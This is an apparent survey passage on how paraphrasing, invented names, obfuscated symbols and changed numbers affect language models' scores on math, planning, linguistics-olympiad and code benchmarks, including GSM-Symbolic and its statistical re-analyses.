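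Repeated sampling can reveal ambiguity in a problem's wording. In one GSM8K problem, Jenna has 4 roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and the question is how much each roommate pays per year. The answer key divides the bill among five people, which gives $240. With the original wording, GPT-3.5-turbo gave this answer in only 15% of attempts, and 80% of its answers were $300, from dividing by four. When the paraphrase stated that Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", the solve rate rose to 95%. The model could do the arithmetic, but it had usually interpreted "roommates" differently from the person who wrote the key.

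Catching a misplaced value requires inspecting the steps, as Puduppully and colleagues did with iGSM. Similar names make this error more likely. In GSM-∞, "the number of adult eagle in Bundle Ranch" and "the number of adult eagle in Hamilton Farm" may appear a few words apart. Singh and colleagues found related failures by hand. When a problem described a quantity as twice the previous one up to a certain point, models often stopped the doubling in the wrong place. Singh and colleagues did not count how many errors had each cause.

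Unfamiliarity is the hardest to isolate. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on iGSM, and it learned to solve the problems almost perfectly, so the stiff sentences contain all the information a solver needs. But training could have helped either by making the pattern familiar or by teaching the model to resolve its ambiguities.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, separate reading from solving another way. They turned abstract contest problems into stories and tested whether models could recover the mathematical problem from the text. GPT-5 did so 81.4% of the time on average, and when it did, it answered correctly in 82.7% of cases. Its errors therefore came from both reading and solving. The test does not show whether a reading error came from ambiguity, a misplaced value or unfamiliar wording.

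The overall scores in MathRobust-LV, GSM-SEM and *Syntactic Blind Spots* cannot separate the three causes, because each rewrite changes several features at once. Kirtane and colleagues acknowledge that a new story may have an unfamiliar subject as well as unfamiliar language.

### Can natural wording make a problem too easy?

Natural wording also carries a risk, because a generated problem that sounds like a textbook exercise may lead a model to recall a familiar solution.

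GSM-SEM includes a case in which Llama 4 Maverick gave the original problem's answer to a rewritten version. In the original, someone has 15 liters of a peach drink that is four-sixths water, spills 6 liters of it, and adds the rest to 20 liters of a grape drink that is two-fifths water. The mixture contains 9 × 2/3 + 20 × 2/5 = 14 liters of water. The rewrite mistakenly made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4, but the model still answered 14. Near the start of its response it multiplied 9 by 2/3, a fraction that appears nowhere in the new question, so it had evidently recalled the published solution.

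A model may also react to a sentence pattern without recalling any particular problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a 2025 paper on links between sentence patterns and subject areas, describes a test for this that keeps the grammatical pattern of a training sentence but replaces its words with synonyms, opposites or nonsense. If the model still gives the answer it learned for the original sentence, it is responding to the pattern rather than the meaning.

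Familiarity cannot explain every effect of wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which models failed the original question but succeeded on a paraphrase. A model that had memorized the original would normally do better on it than on the paraphrase.

Singh and colleagues also looked at whether the effect of rewording depends on a benchmark's age. For two models, accuracy fell by about 5 points on rewritten problems from BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, but not on those from a dataset released in November 2025. This would fit the idea that rewording removes familiar cues, but the two datasets test different skills and some of the rewriting is faulty. In one BIG-Bench Hard variant, the period asked for runs from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m., but the option marked correct ends at 8 p.m.

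GSM-∞'s repair probably carries little of this risk. The new names are easier to read, but the sentences around them still look nothing like those in published word problems. Those sentences do help the model in another way, because phrases such as "2 times" and "the difference between" state the operation directly.

### The effect in recent models

The table shows results for some of the newest models in these studies. The GSM-SEM results are for the unfiltered variants at medium reasoning effort.

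| Model | Problems and change | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GSM8K, plain paraphrase | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K, plain paraphrase | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | GSM8K, new story | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K, new story | −2.8 |
| GPT-5 | MathRobust-LV, new story and wording | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024, abstract problem turned into a story | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025, abstract problem turned into a story | −10.0 |
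| K2-Horizon-375B | AIME 2026, paraphrase | −3.3 |

The last result comes from *Magenta* (2026), which presents a system that combines a language model with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A smaller model in the same test, K2-Horizon-7B, lost 10 points. With the Magenta system, both models solved every problem in both wordings.

Of the four GSM8K results in the table, only GPT-5.1's drop on new stories is statistically significant. The AIME drops look larger, but each contest has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem and 10 points is three. The AIME 2024 and 2025 results may also reflect a loss of familiarity, since the original problems circulated widely before the test. Cao and colleagues made two more sets of stories from the 2024 problems, and GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over all three sets, close to the 83.3% it scored on the first.

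For these models, plain rewording of an easy problem lowers scores by between 0 and about 2 points. The drop may be larger on problems near the limit of a model's ability, but the samples are too small for a firm estimate. An average can also hide instability on individual questions. Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that all their models had judged correctly in the original form. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of these theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%. Each theorem had about six rewordings, so the chance that a given rewording changed Haiku's answer was much lower than 41.9%.

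Spelling errors lower accuracy more than rewording does. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, and GSM8K was the most vulnerable task. A generator that spells every word correctly avoids this problem, even if its sentences are stiff.

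## Can world knowledge stand in for reasoning, or mislead it?

Besides paraphrasing a problem, an experimenter can keep its wording and change its subject, as in the comparison of spiders with invented dorvits. This tests whether a model's knowledge of the world affects its answers.

### Content effects in people and models

Psychologists use the term "content effect" when accuracy depends on whether the subject matter agrees with what the reasoner already believes, and they studied this effect in people decades before language models existed. For example, this argument is invalid: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. Many people accept the argument anyway because its conclusion is obviously true. Far fewer accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays",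 although the logic is identical.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models three kinds of new problems.

- In the comparison task, the solver completes a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." The correct ending, "seas are smaller than puddles", contradicts common knowledge.
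- In the syllogism task, the solver judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises, as in the argument about students.
- In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver chooses which two cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 breaks the rule. In a realistic version, each card stands for a person, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the answer is beer and 16.

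The first two tasks had believable versions, in which common knowledge supported the correct answer, and unbelievable versions, in which it contradicted that answer. The Wason task used realistic rules in some versions and arbitrary rules in others. Each task also had a version with made-up words, which should neither help nor hinder reasoning.

On the easy comparison task, Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of content on accuracy in people or in any model. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. Their most common mistake was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Realistic rules helped people on the Wason task and significantly helped three of the five models.

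The models tested were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, all now several generations old, so the results don't show how current models behave. The design is still useful because it tests separately whether world knowledge helps or harms reasoning. The more recent experiments below mostly remove the meaning from names instead of making conclusions unbelievable.

### Three ways to keep knowledge out

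Benchmark designers have three main ways to stop a model from using facts about the world. The table gives an example of each.

| Control | Example | Knowledge that still helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words without real places or names | "Adult eagles in Bundle Ranch" | Eagles are animals | The model may have expectations about eagles |
| Invented names of the right type | Toronto becomes "Metrovale" | Cities have universities | The new name may hint at the old one |
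| Meaningless strings | "Pick up" becomes something like "xk7qf" | Almost none | The strings are hard to keep apart |

GSM-∞ uses the first control and could not simply switch to the third. In the eagle problem, the solver has to add eagles and owls to get the total number of adult animals. If random strings replaced "eagle" and "owl", nothing in the text would identify them as animals, and the problem would have no definite answer. Lampinen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the Wason task, where nonsense words sometimes changed the required inference. Meaningless strings work best when formal rules define everything, as in planning problems, games and computer programs.

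### Invented names and parallel worlds

*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that replacing real names with invented ones can fail. The new name can leak information about the original: if Tokyo becomes "Torioka", the name still sounds Japanese, so a model may continue to use its knowledge of Japan. Careless replacement can also make a sentence incoherent, for example by turning "Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver" into "Silvercrest Collegiate was born in Sarah Thompson". A model may then fail because the sentence makes no sense, rather than because a familiar fact is missing.

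To avoid both problems, Gu and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave each person, place or organization a new name of the same type. Related names change together. For example, if the city of Vancouver becomes Metronis, its namesake George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. They also shifted all dates by the same amount, so parents are still born before their children.

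A language model then wrote articles about the invented world, and the researchers put the real names back to produce a matching set about the real one. They started with the invented world because a model writing about Austria might add a fact about Vienna from memory, which it can't do for a country that doesn't exist. Finally, they told a model that the names were disguised, asked it to identify the subject of each page, and deleted every page whose subject it identified correctly.

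This produced two collections of more than 6,000 articles with the same sentences and links but different names. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as

KA = *P*(real) − *P*(invented)

where *P* is a model's score on the same task in each world. One task consists of questions that combine facts from several articles, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" The table shows results for GPT-5-mini. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

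| What the model receives | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| The question and the results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Several searches, alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the necessary articles, plus irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The first row measures recall alone, since nobody could answer a question about an invented world without reading about it. In the next two rows, part of the gap comes from the search tool, which relies on a language model. With one search, the tool found 56% of the necessary articles about the real world and 45% of those about the invented one.

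The last row is the closest to a word problem, where the text supplies every necessary quantity. All four models in this comparison instead scored higher with invented names, by up to 10.3 points for gpt-oss-20b. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distracted the models from the articles they were given.

Knowledge still helped in a second task, in which a model clicks from page to page until it reaches a target. GPT-5-mini could read the full text of each page, but it succeeded 52.3% of the time in the real world and only 30.6% in the invented one. A model can use prior knowledge that Ghent is in Belgium to predict that the page on Ghent leads toward Brussels, but in the invented world it has to find such connections by exploring.

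### Respelling a language without breaking its grammar

In linguistics olympiads, students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. These problems test reasoning well when the solver doesn't know the language, but a model that can already translate Welsh doesn't need to work out Welsh grammar. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the spelling of the languages in 82 problems from the United Kingdom's olympiad.

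Swapping letters at random could break the puzzles, which often depend on relationships between sounds. Turkish has a suffix meaning "without" whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. After *e* or *i* it is *-siz*, and after *o* or *u* it is *-suz*, so *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless) and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (unsalted). If a program exchanges *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* everywhere, the words become *ov*, *ovsuz*, *tiz* and *tizsiz*, which no longer look like the Turkish originals but follow the same pattern. If the program exchanged only *e* and *o*, *evsiz* would become *ovsiz*, and the suffix would no longer match the vowel before it.

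Experts therefore wrote a separate set of permitted letter changes for each problem. Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the altered problems and confirmed that the same reasoning steps still solved them.

The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the respelled ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled set, with 81% on the easiest level but no more than 31% on the hardest. Khouja and colleagues also tested problems from the 2025 olympiad before they were published and again found a drop. Prior exposure to the problems therefore can't explain the whole effect, although knowledge of the languages could.

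A further check measured what models could answer without reasoning. The researchers removed the translated examples, which left too little information to solve the problems. On the questions that were hardest to guess, GPT-4o still got about 7% right with the original spelling, sometimes by simply translating into Welsh, and about 1% with the new spelling.

The new spelling may also be harder to read. In a randomized trial with 172 people on six fairly easy problems, participants performed 5.7% worse on the respelled versions. This suggests that unfamiliar text can lower scores even when the solver has little prior knowledge to rely on. However, subtracting this figure from the models' 11-point drop would not isolate the effect of knowledge, because people and models read text differently and the models faced a wider range of problems.

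### Mystery Blocksworld

A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, a classic example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block with another on top. The action names, such as "pick up" and "put down", mean nearly what they do in everyday English, so a model may choose sensible moves without relying much on the formal rules.

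Mystery Blocksworld, part of a 2023 planning benchmark called PlanBench, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of obfuscation reduced ordinary language models' accuracy to nearly zero, while early reasoning models solved 20–30% of the problems. On their own set of 300 four-block puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 18%.

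Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

| Model | Standard names | Random strings | Change |
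|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planning program in the comparison, solved 234 tasks. It scores the same in both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it when the names were random strings, so the old finding that obfuscation leaves language models almost unable to solve these tasks no longer holds.

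Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. A benchmark with a lower limit might therefore show a larger drop simply because the model would run out of tokens before it finished.

### Structure and meaning in the same tasks

Obfuscation is a useful control because it changes a task's names but not its difficulty as a search problem. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) uses it this way, defining a task's structural difficulty as the length of its shortest plan. A decades-old formula estimates this length well without solving the task (the rank correlation was 0.93). The formula ignores what the actions are called, and no formula that does so could predict an effect of renaming.

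They then replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks in stages. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, and 47.5% with half replaced. In the last two stages, it solved 37.5% and 40.0%.

The number of tasks solved fell from 27 to 16 overall, though the exact size of the decline is uncertain because the model dates from 2024. Most of the decline came in the middle stages, which suggests that a few surviving names can give a model useful hints about the rest. The model never refused a task, but it failed more often because it wrote actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow.

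Some of those failures may have little to do with planning. An action counts as an error if its name doesn't appear in the renamed rules, so a model that plans correctly but miscopies a meaningless name still fails.

### Why the choice of replacement matters

If obfuscation only removed knowledge, any meaningless replacement would have about the same effect. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, using general game playing, where a program receives a game's rules in a logical language. Models received the rules of 35 games along with five moves and had to give the complete resulting position. The table shows how often they got it exactly right.

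| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") | Unrelated words ("chair", "forest") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Unrelated words were the hardest for every model, probably because their ordinary meanings interfered with their roles in the game. The researchers suggest that models may confuse numbered placeholders because they look so similar. Random strings are easier to tell apart. All four models did better with random strings than with placeholders on a measure that gives partial credit. On exact positions, only two did better with random strings, and the differences for the other two were small.

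Obfuscation also lowered accuracy more on longer problems. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 8.9 points lower after one move and 18.1 points lower after ten.

The original names also sometimes caused errors. In a game called *farmers*, players who buy or grow one commodity should, by common sense, give up the one they held before, but the published rules omit this. The models applied the missing rule anyway and gave positions that were wrong under the rules as written. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes, so it could read the rules correctly, but it still relied on common assumptions about trade while simulating the game.

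### Programs without meaningful names

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change how it behaves, so code offers another clean test. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables and functions in programs, then asked models to summarize a program or predict its output.

Renaming hurt summaries most when the original names were descriptive. GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes (bundles of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognized one program as a Minesweeper game with the original names, but described the code line by line with the new names. On solutions to programming contests, whose variables usually already have names like *a* and *n*, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

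A summary of a program should arguably use its names, since they record what the programmer intended, but the names should not affect the program's output. Yet changing them also lowered accuracy at predicting the output of 96 contest programs, by an amount that depended on the kind of name. The table gives the average over four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

| New names | Example | Average accuracy |
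|---|---|---|
| Original | | 90.4% |
| Misleading | A function that adds numbers is called "compute_max" | 87.2% |
| Numbered placeholders | "var1", "var2" | 83.5% |
| Terms from another field | "glucagon_d6" | 81.1% |
| Near-identical strings | "11111111" | 76.3% |

Names that are hard to tell apart hurt performance the most, and misleading names hurt it the least. If the models had depended mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm. Much of the drop on these programs therefore probably comes from difficulty keeping track of symbols.

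Le and colleagues found some direct evidence of recall. They gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, then counted how often a model answered with the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times on the contest programs with their original names, five times when near-identical strings replaced the names, and three times when misleading names did. Familiar names seem to have helped the model retrieve an answer it had seen before. This is contamination rather than world knowledge, and the counts are small.

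### How a model learns what "attack" means

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied the internals of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on Mystery Blocksworld. They used 15 sets of replacement words for the same 300 puzzles. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with the standard words, but only 5% to 47% with replacements, depending on the set.

The hardest sets used related words, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest". These words form a coherent story, which appears to make their usual meanings harder to set aside. Unrelated words were easier. One set used random strings, which have no meaning, but the model still recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld, perhaps because a similar version was in its training data. It solved that puzzle after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000–20,000 for the other sets.

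A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with context. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded these representations for each action as the reasoning progressed. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representation of "attack" became more like those of the words that stood for "pick up" in other sets. The model gradually built a representation of the action's role in the puzzle that was largely independent of the action's name.

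To test whether this helped, the researchers took representations from late in successful solutions, averaged them over the different sets of words, and inserted them early in new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points. Even random noise helped when inserted in the model's early layers, which fits the idea that the words' ordinary meanings were interfering. These experiments cover only one model and one kind of puzzle, but they suggest that the model needs the extra tokens to learn what the new names stand for before it can plan with them.

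### Interpreting a drop

GPT-5 solved 53 fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced the names. With the original names, it may have solved some of those 53 by following familiar patterns suggested by words like "truck" and "load", without working through the rules. In others it may have reasoned through the rules and used the names as memory aids, much as a programmer finds "total_price" easier to follow than "var17". It may also have found correct plans for some of the tasks with random strings, then miscopied a string. Only the tasks solved from familiar patterns would make the standard score overstate GPT-5's reasoning, and we can't tell from the total how many there were.

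A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model's performance depends on the names, but not that its earlier success was recall. Researchers can test for recall more directly by withholding the information needed for an answer, as Khouja and colleagues did. Using several kinds of replacement also helps, because if the drop varies widely between them, the replacements themselves must cause part of it. If Kharlapenko and colleagues had tested only one set of words, they might have reported an accuracy of 5% or 47% for the same model on the same puzzles.

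The score after obfuscation is often more informative than the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, and it can't have done so by using the everyday meanings of the removed words. It could still have drawn on memory of the domains, since its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. But recognition gave it no obvious advantage, because the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it often recognized and from 141 to 134 in the four it never did.

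## Do changed names lower scores, or changed numbers?

Swapping one ordinary name or number for another is a milder test than replacing "pick up" with "attack" in a planning problem. The new problem reads as naturally as the original and takes the same steps to solve. If a model's accuracy still falls, it may have memorized the original. But a swap can also make a problem harder, and this happens much more easily with new numbers than with new names.

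### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by marking the names and numbers that could change. They gave each number a range and, where necessary, a condition, such as being divisible by another number so that the answer stays whole. They generated 50 variants of each template, making 50 sets of 100 problems. They checked ten variants of each template by hand and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

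They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. The table shows seven of them, with both names and numbers changed in the variants.

| Model | Original 100 problems | Variants | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | −3.7 |
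| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although every set requires the same steps.

When only the names changed, a model's scores on the 50 sets were usually spread around its score on the originals, so new names made little difference on average. New numbers lowered the average and widened the spread for almost every model. Changing both lowered the average further.

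Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were probably reproducing solution steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning formally. They counted even the small spread from new names as evidence, since a student who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses. They also had evidence that didn't depend on changing names or numbers. When they added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, many models subtracted the five. o1-preview scored 77.4% on these problems.

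### Were the drops larger than chance?

Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models and used a more careful statistical test. The 50 variants of one template are not independent, because a model that can't handle the steps will fail most of them. So 5,000 variants carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated problems. The other side of the comparison has only 100 answers per model. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, and generating more variants doesn't reduce it.

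Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic model, which gives each template its own baseline difficulty and then estimates how much harder or easier the variants are than the originals:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + *b* × *V*

Here *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model is "mixed" because it combines one effect *b* that all templates share with baselines that vary by template.

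The odds ratio is e^*b*, and a value below 1 means that the variants are harder. For Phi-2 it was 0.23. If Phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving an original problem (odds of 1), its odds of solving a variant are 0.23, which is a 19% chance.

To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They fitted the model to this sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. They called a change significant if almost all the fits agreed on its direction.

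Only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, and all 8 fell. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive even if there were no real effect. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the repeat experiment, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the 20 models lost 5.3 points on average. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those problems are by chance easier than their variants, all the models will tend to do worse on the variants, however they reason.

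An earlier critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) used the published scores and found that only 4 of the 25 models changed significantly, three for the worse and one for the better. Two of those four results look like copying errors. The published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, with the same spread, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. Llama3-8b also has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in the published table, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points, where the table shows a gain of 13.6.

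In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that if a model truly reasons and solves the original problem, it should also solve every version that changes only the names, because the arithmetic stays the same. Gemma2-9b did not, which is good evidence that its answers to individual problems depended on the names. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, since changing the names turned some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse, much as paraphrases do.

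### Larger numbers as a confound

Ivanova and colleagues noticed GSM-Symbolic's shift toward larger numbers in the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, which is about a child's toys. The original problem has 62 toys in total, and its answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and allows only answers from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed the pattern across the whole benchmark with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They obtained 0.12, which means that for some cutoff, the share of integers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

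To find out how much this matters, they calculated a digit load for each problem:

digit load = sum of log₁₀(*n*) over all integers *n* written as numerals

The base-10 logarithm rises by 1 each time a number becomes ten times larger, so it roughly tracks the number of digits. When Alice has 5 apples and gives away 2, the load is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.0. In the variant where Maria has 61 apples and gives away 17, it is 1.79 + 1.23 = 3.0. The load excludes numbers written as words, such as "three" and "half".

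For Phi-2, each extra unit of digit load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. Two extra units, as in Maria's problem, multiply them by about 0.58. Phi-2 would then solve 37% of the time a problem it would otherwise solve half the time, even though the reasoning is the same.

The researchers next added digit load to the mixed-effects model, in effect comparing originals with variants whose numbers were equally large. The table shows the eight models whose scores had changed significantly.

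| Model | Odds ratio for variants | Odds ratio after controlling for digit load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

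The control removed significance in half the cases, but this doesn't mean larger numbers explain half the effect. They seem to explain a good part of it for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma-2b's odds ratio barely changed, and its result only just lost significance. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, larger numbers explain none of the effect.

Digit load is also a crude measure, because it ignores fractions, decimals and whether an addition requires carrying. A second experiment tested the effect of arithmetic more directly by asking the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the calculating. With the simpler of two prompts, Phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. Its 20-point drop in the repeat experiment had disappeared, which suggests that arithmetic caused most of the drop, although controlling for digit load had left much of it unexplained.

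Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. The effect of this small difference grows with the number of equations in a solution. With four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 96% to 93%, which could account for 2 or 3 of the 7.9 points that this model lost in their test.

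Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the drop in Gemma-2-9b's and Mathstral's scores than patterns learned in training. The drop was significant with the standard GSM8K prompt but not with any of four reworded prompts. They acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same result.

The experiment therefore gives little support to the broad claim that language models don't reason. It does suggest that some small models had an advantage on the published problems. The re-evaluation covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all now old, so it can't show how current models respond when the numbers change.

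### Newer models in nine languages

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and changed names and numbers separately. Its templates come from 248 of the 250 problems in MGSM, a multilingual set of GSM8K problems, and are in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. Each template produced five variants of each type. The table gives average accuracy over the nine languages.

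| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 84.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 73.9% |

New names lowered these models' scores by about 1 point or less, while new numbers lowered them by 4 to 14 points. Xu and colleagues give more prominence to larger drops of 1.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 4.7 for DeepSeek V3, but those come from variants that also contain an irrelevant sentence, for example that Janet's uncle brings her 41 apples every week. With new names alone, each model lost 1.1 points.

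Much of the effect of new numbers again seems to come from arithmetic errors. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the mistakes that two models made on problems with new numbers, and people who checked a sample of the classifications agreed with more than 90% of them. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the problems, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points. DeepSeek V3 made arithmetic errors on 4.0%, and its accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The rules for drawing new numbers ensure a valid answer but don't by themselves keep the numbers as small as before.

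The test conditions probably made these errors more common. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum, so the models had less chance to check their calculations. The drops may be smaller when the same models can reason at length.

The effect of new numbers on DeepSeek V3 also depended on the language. The model lost 5.7 points in English and 10.0 in Twi, where it scored only 48.0% on the original problems. Misunderstandings of the text rose from 1.2% of problems in English to 62.0% in Twi, but the rate of arithmetic errors stayed between about 2% and 6% in every language.

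### Do unfamiliar names matter?

MGSM-Pro also offers some evidence about names from different cultures. The original translations mostly kept English names, sometimes respelled, so a Swahili problem might be about Carla. Native speakers replaced these with local names, such as Zainabu. If it mattered much whether a name fit the language, this change should have had a visible effect, especially in the five African languages.

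Local names did not raise average scores. With them, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost an average of 1.1 points in the African languages and 1.2 in the other four, while DeepSeek V3 lost 0.6 and 1.6. Models may have seen the original problems in training, which would favor the old names and could hide a small benefit from local ones. MGSM-Pro also doesn't test the reverse case, such as Yoruba names in English problems.

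### Renaming variables in harder mathematics

In advanced mathematics, the names to change are those of variables. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students in North America. One problem concerns a buoy with volume *V* = (5/3)π*r*²*h*. The researchers replaced *V*, *r* and *h* in four ways:

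- with descriptive words, such as "volume", "radius" and "altitude"
- with unrelated words, such as "calendar", "monument" and "daybreak"
- with misleading words, so that the volume becomes "surfacearea"
- with garbled strings, such as "mnbvcxza"

Across 18 models, descriptive names left accuracy almost unchanged, and the other three kinds of names lowered it only slightly. The misleading and garbled names had much smaller effects here than meaningless strings did on the older models in planning tasks. A likely reason is that a formula still shows how its quantities are related, whatever they are called.

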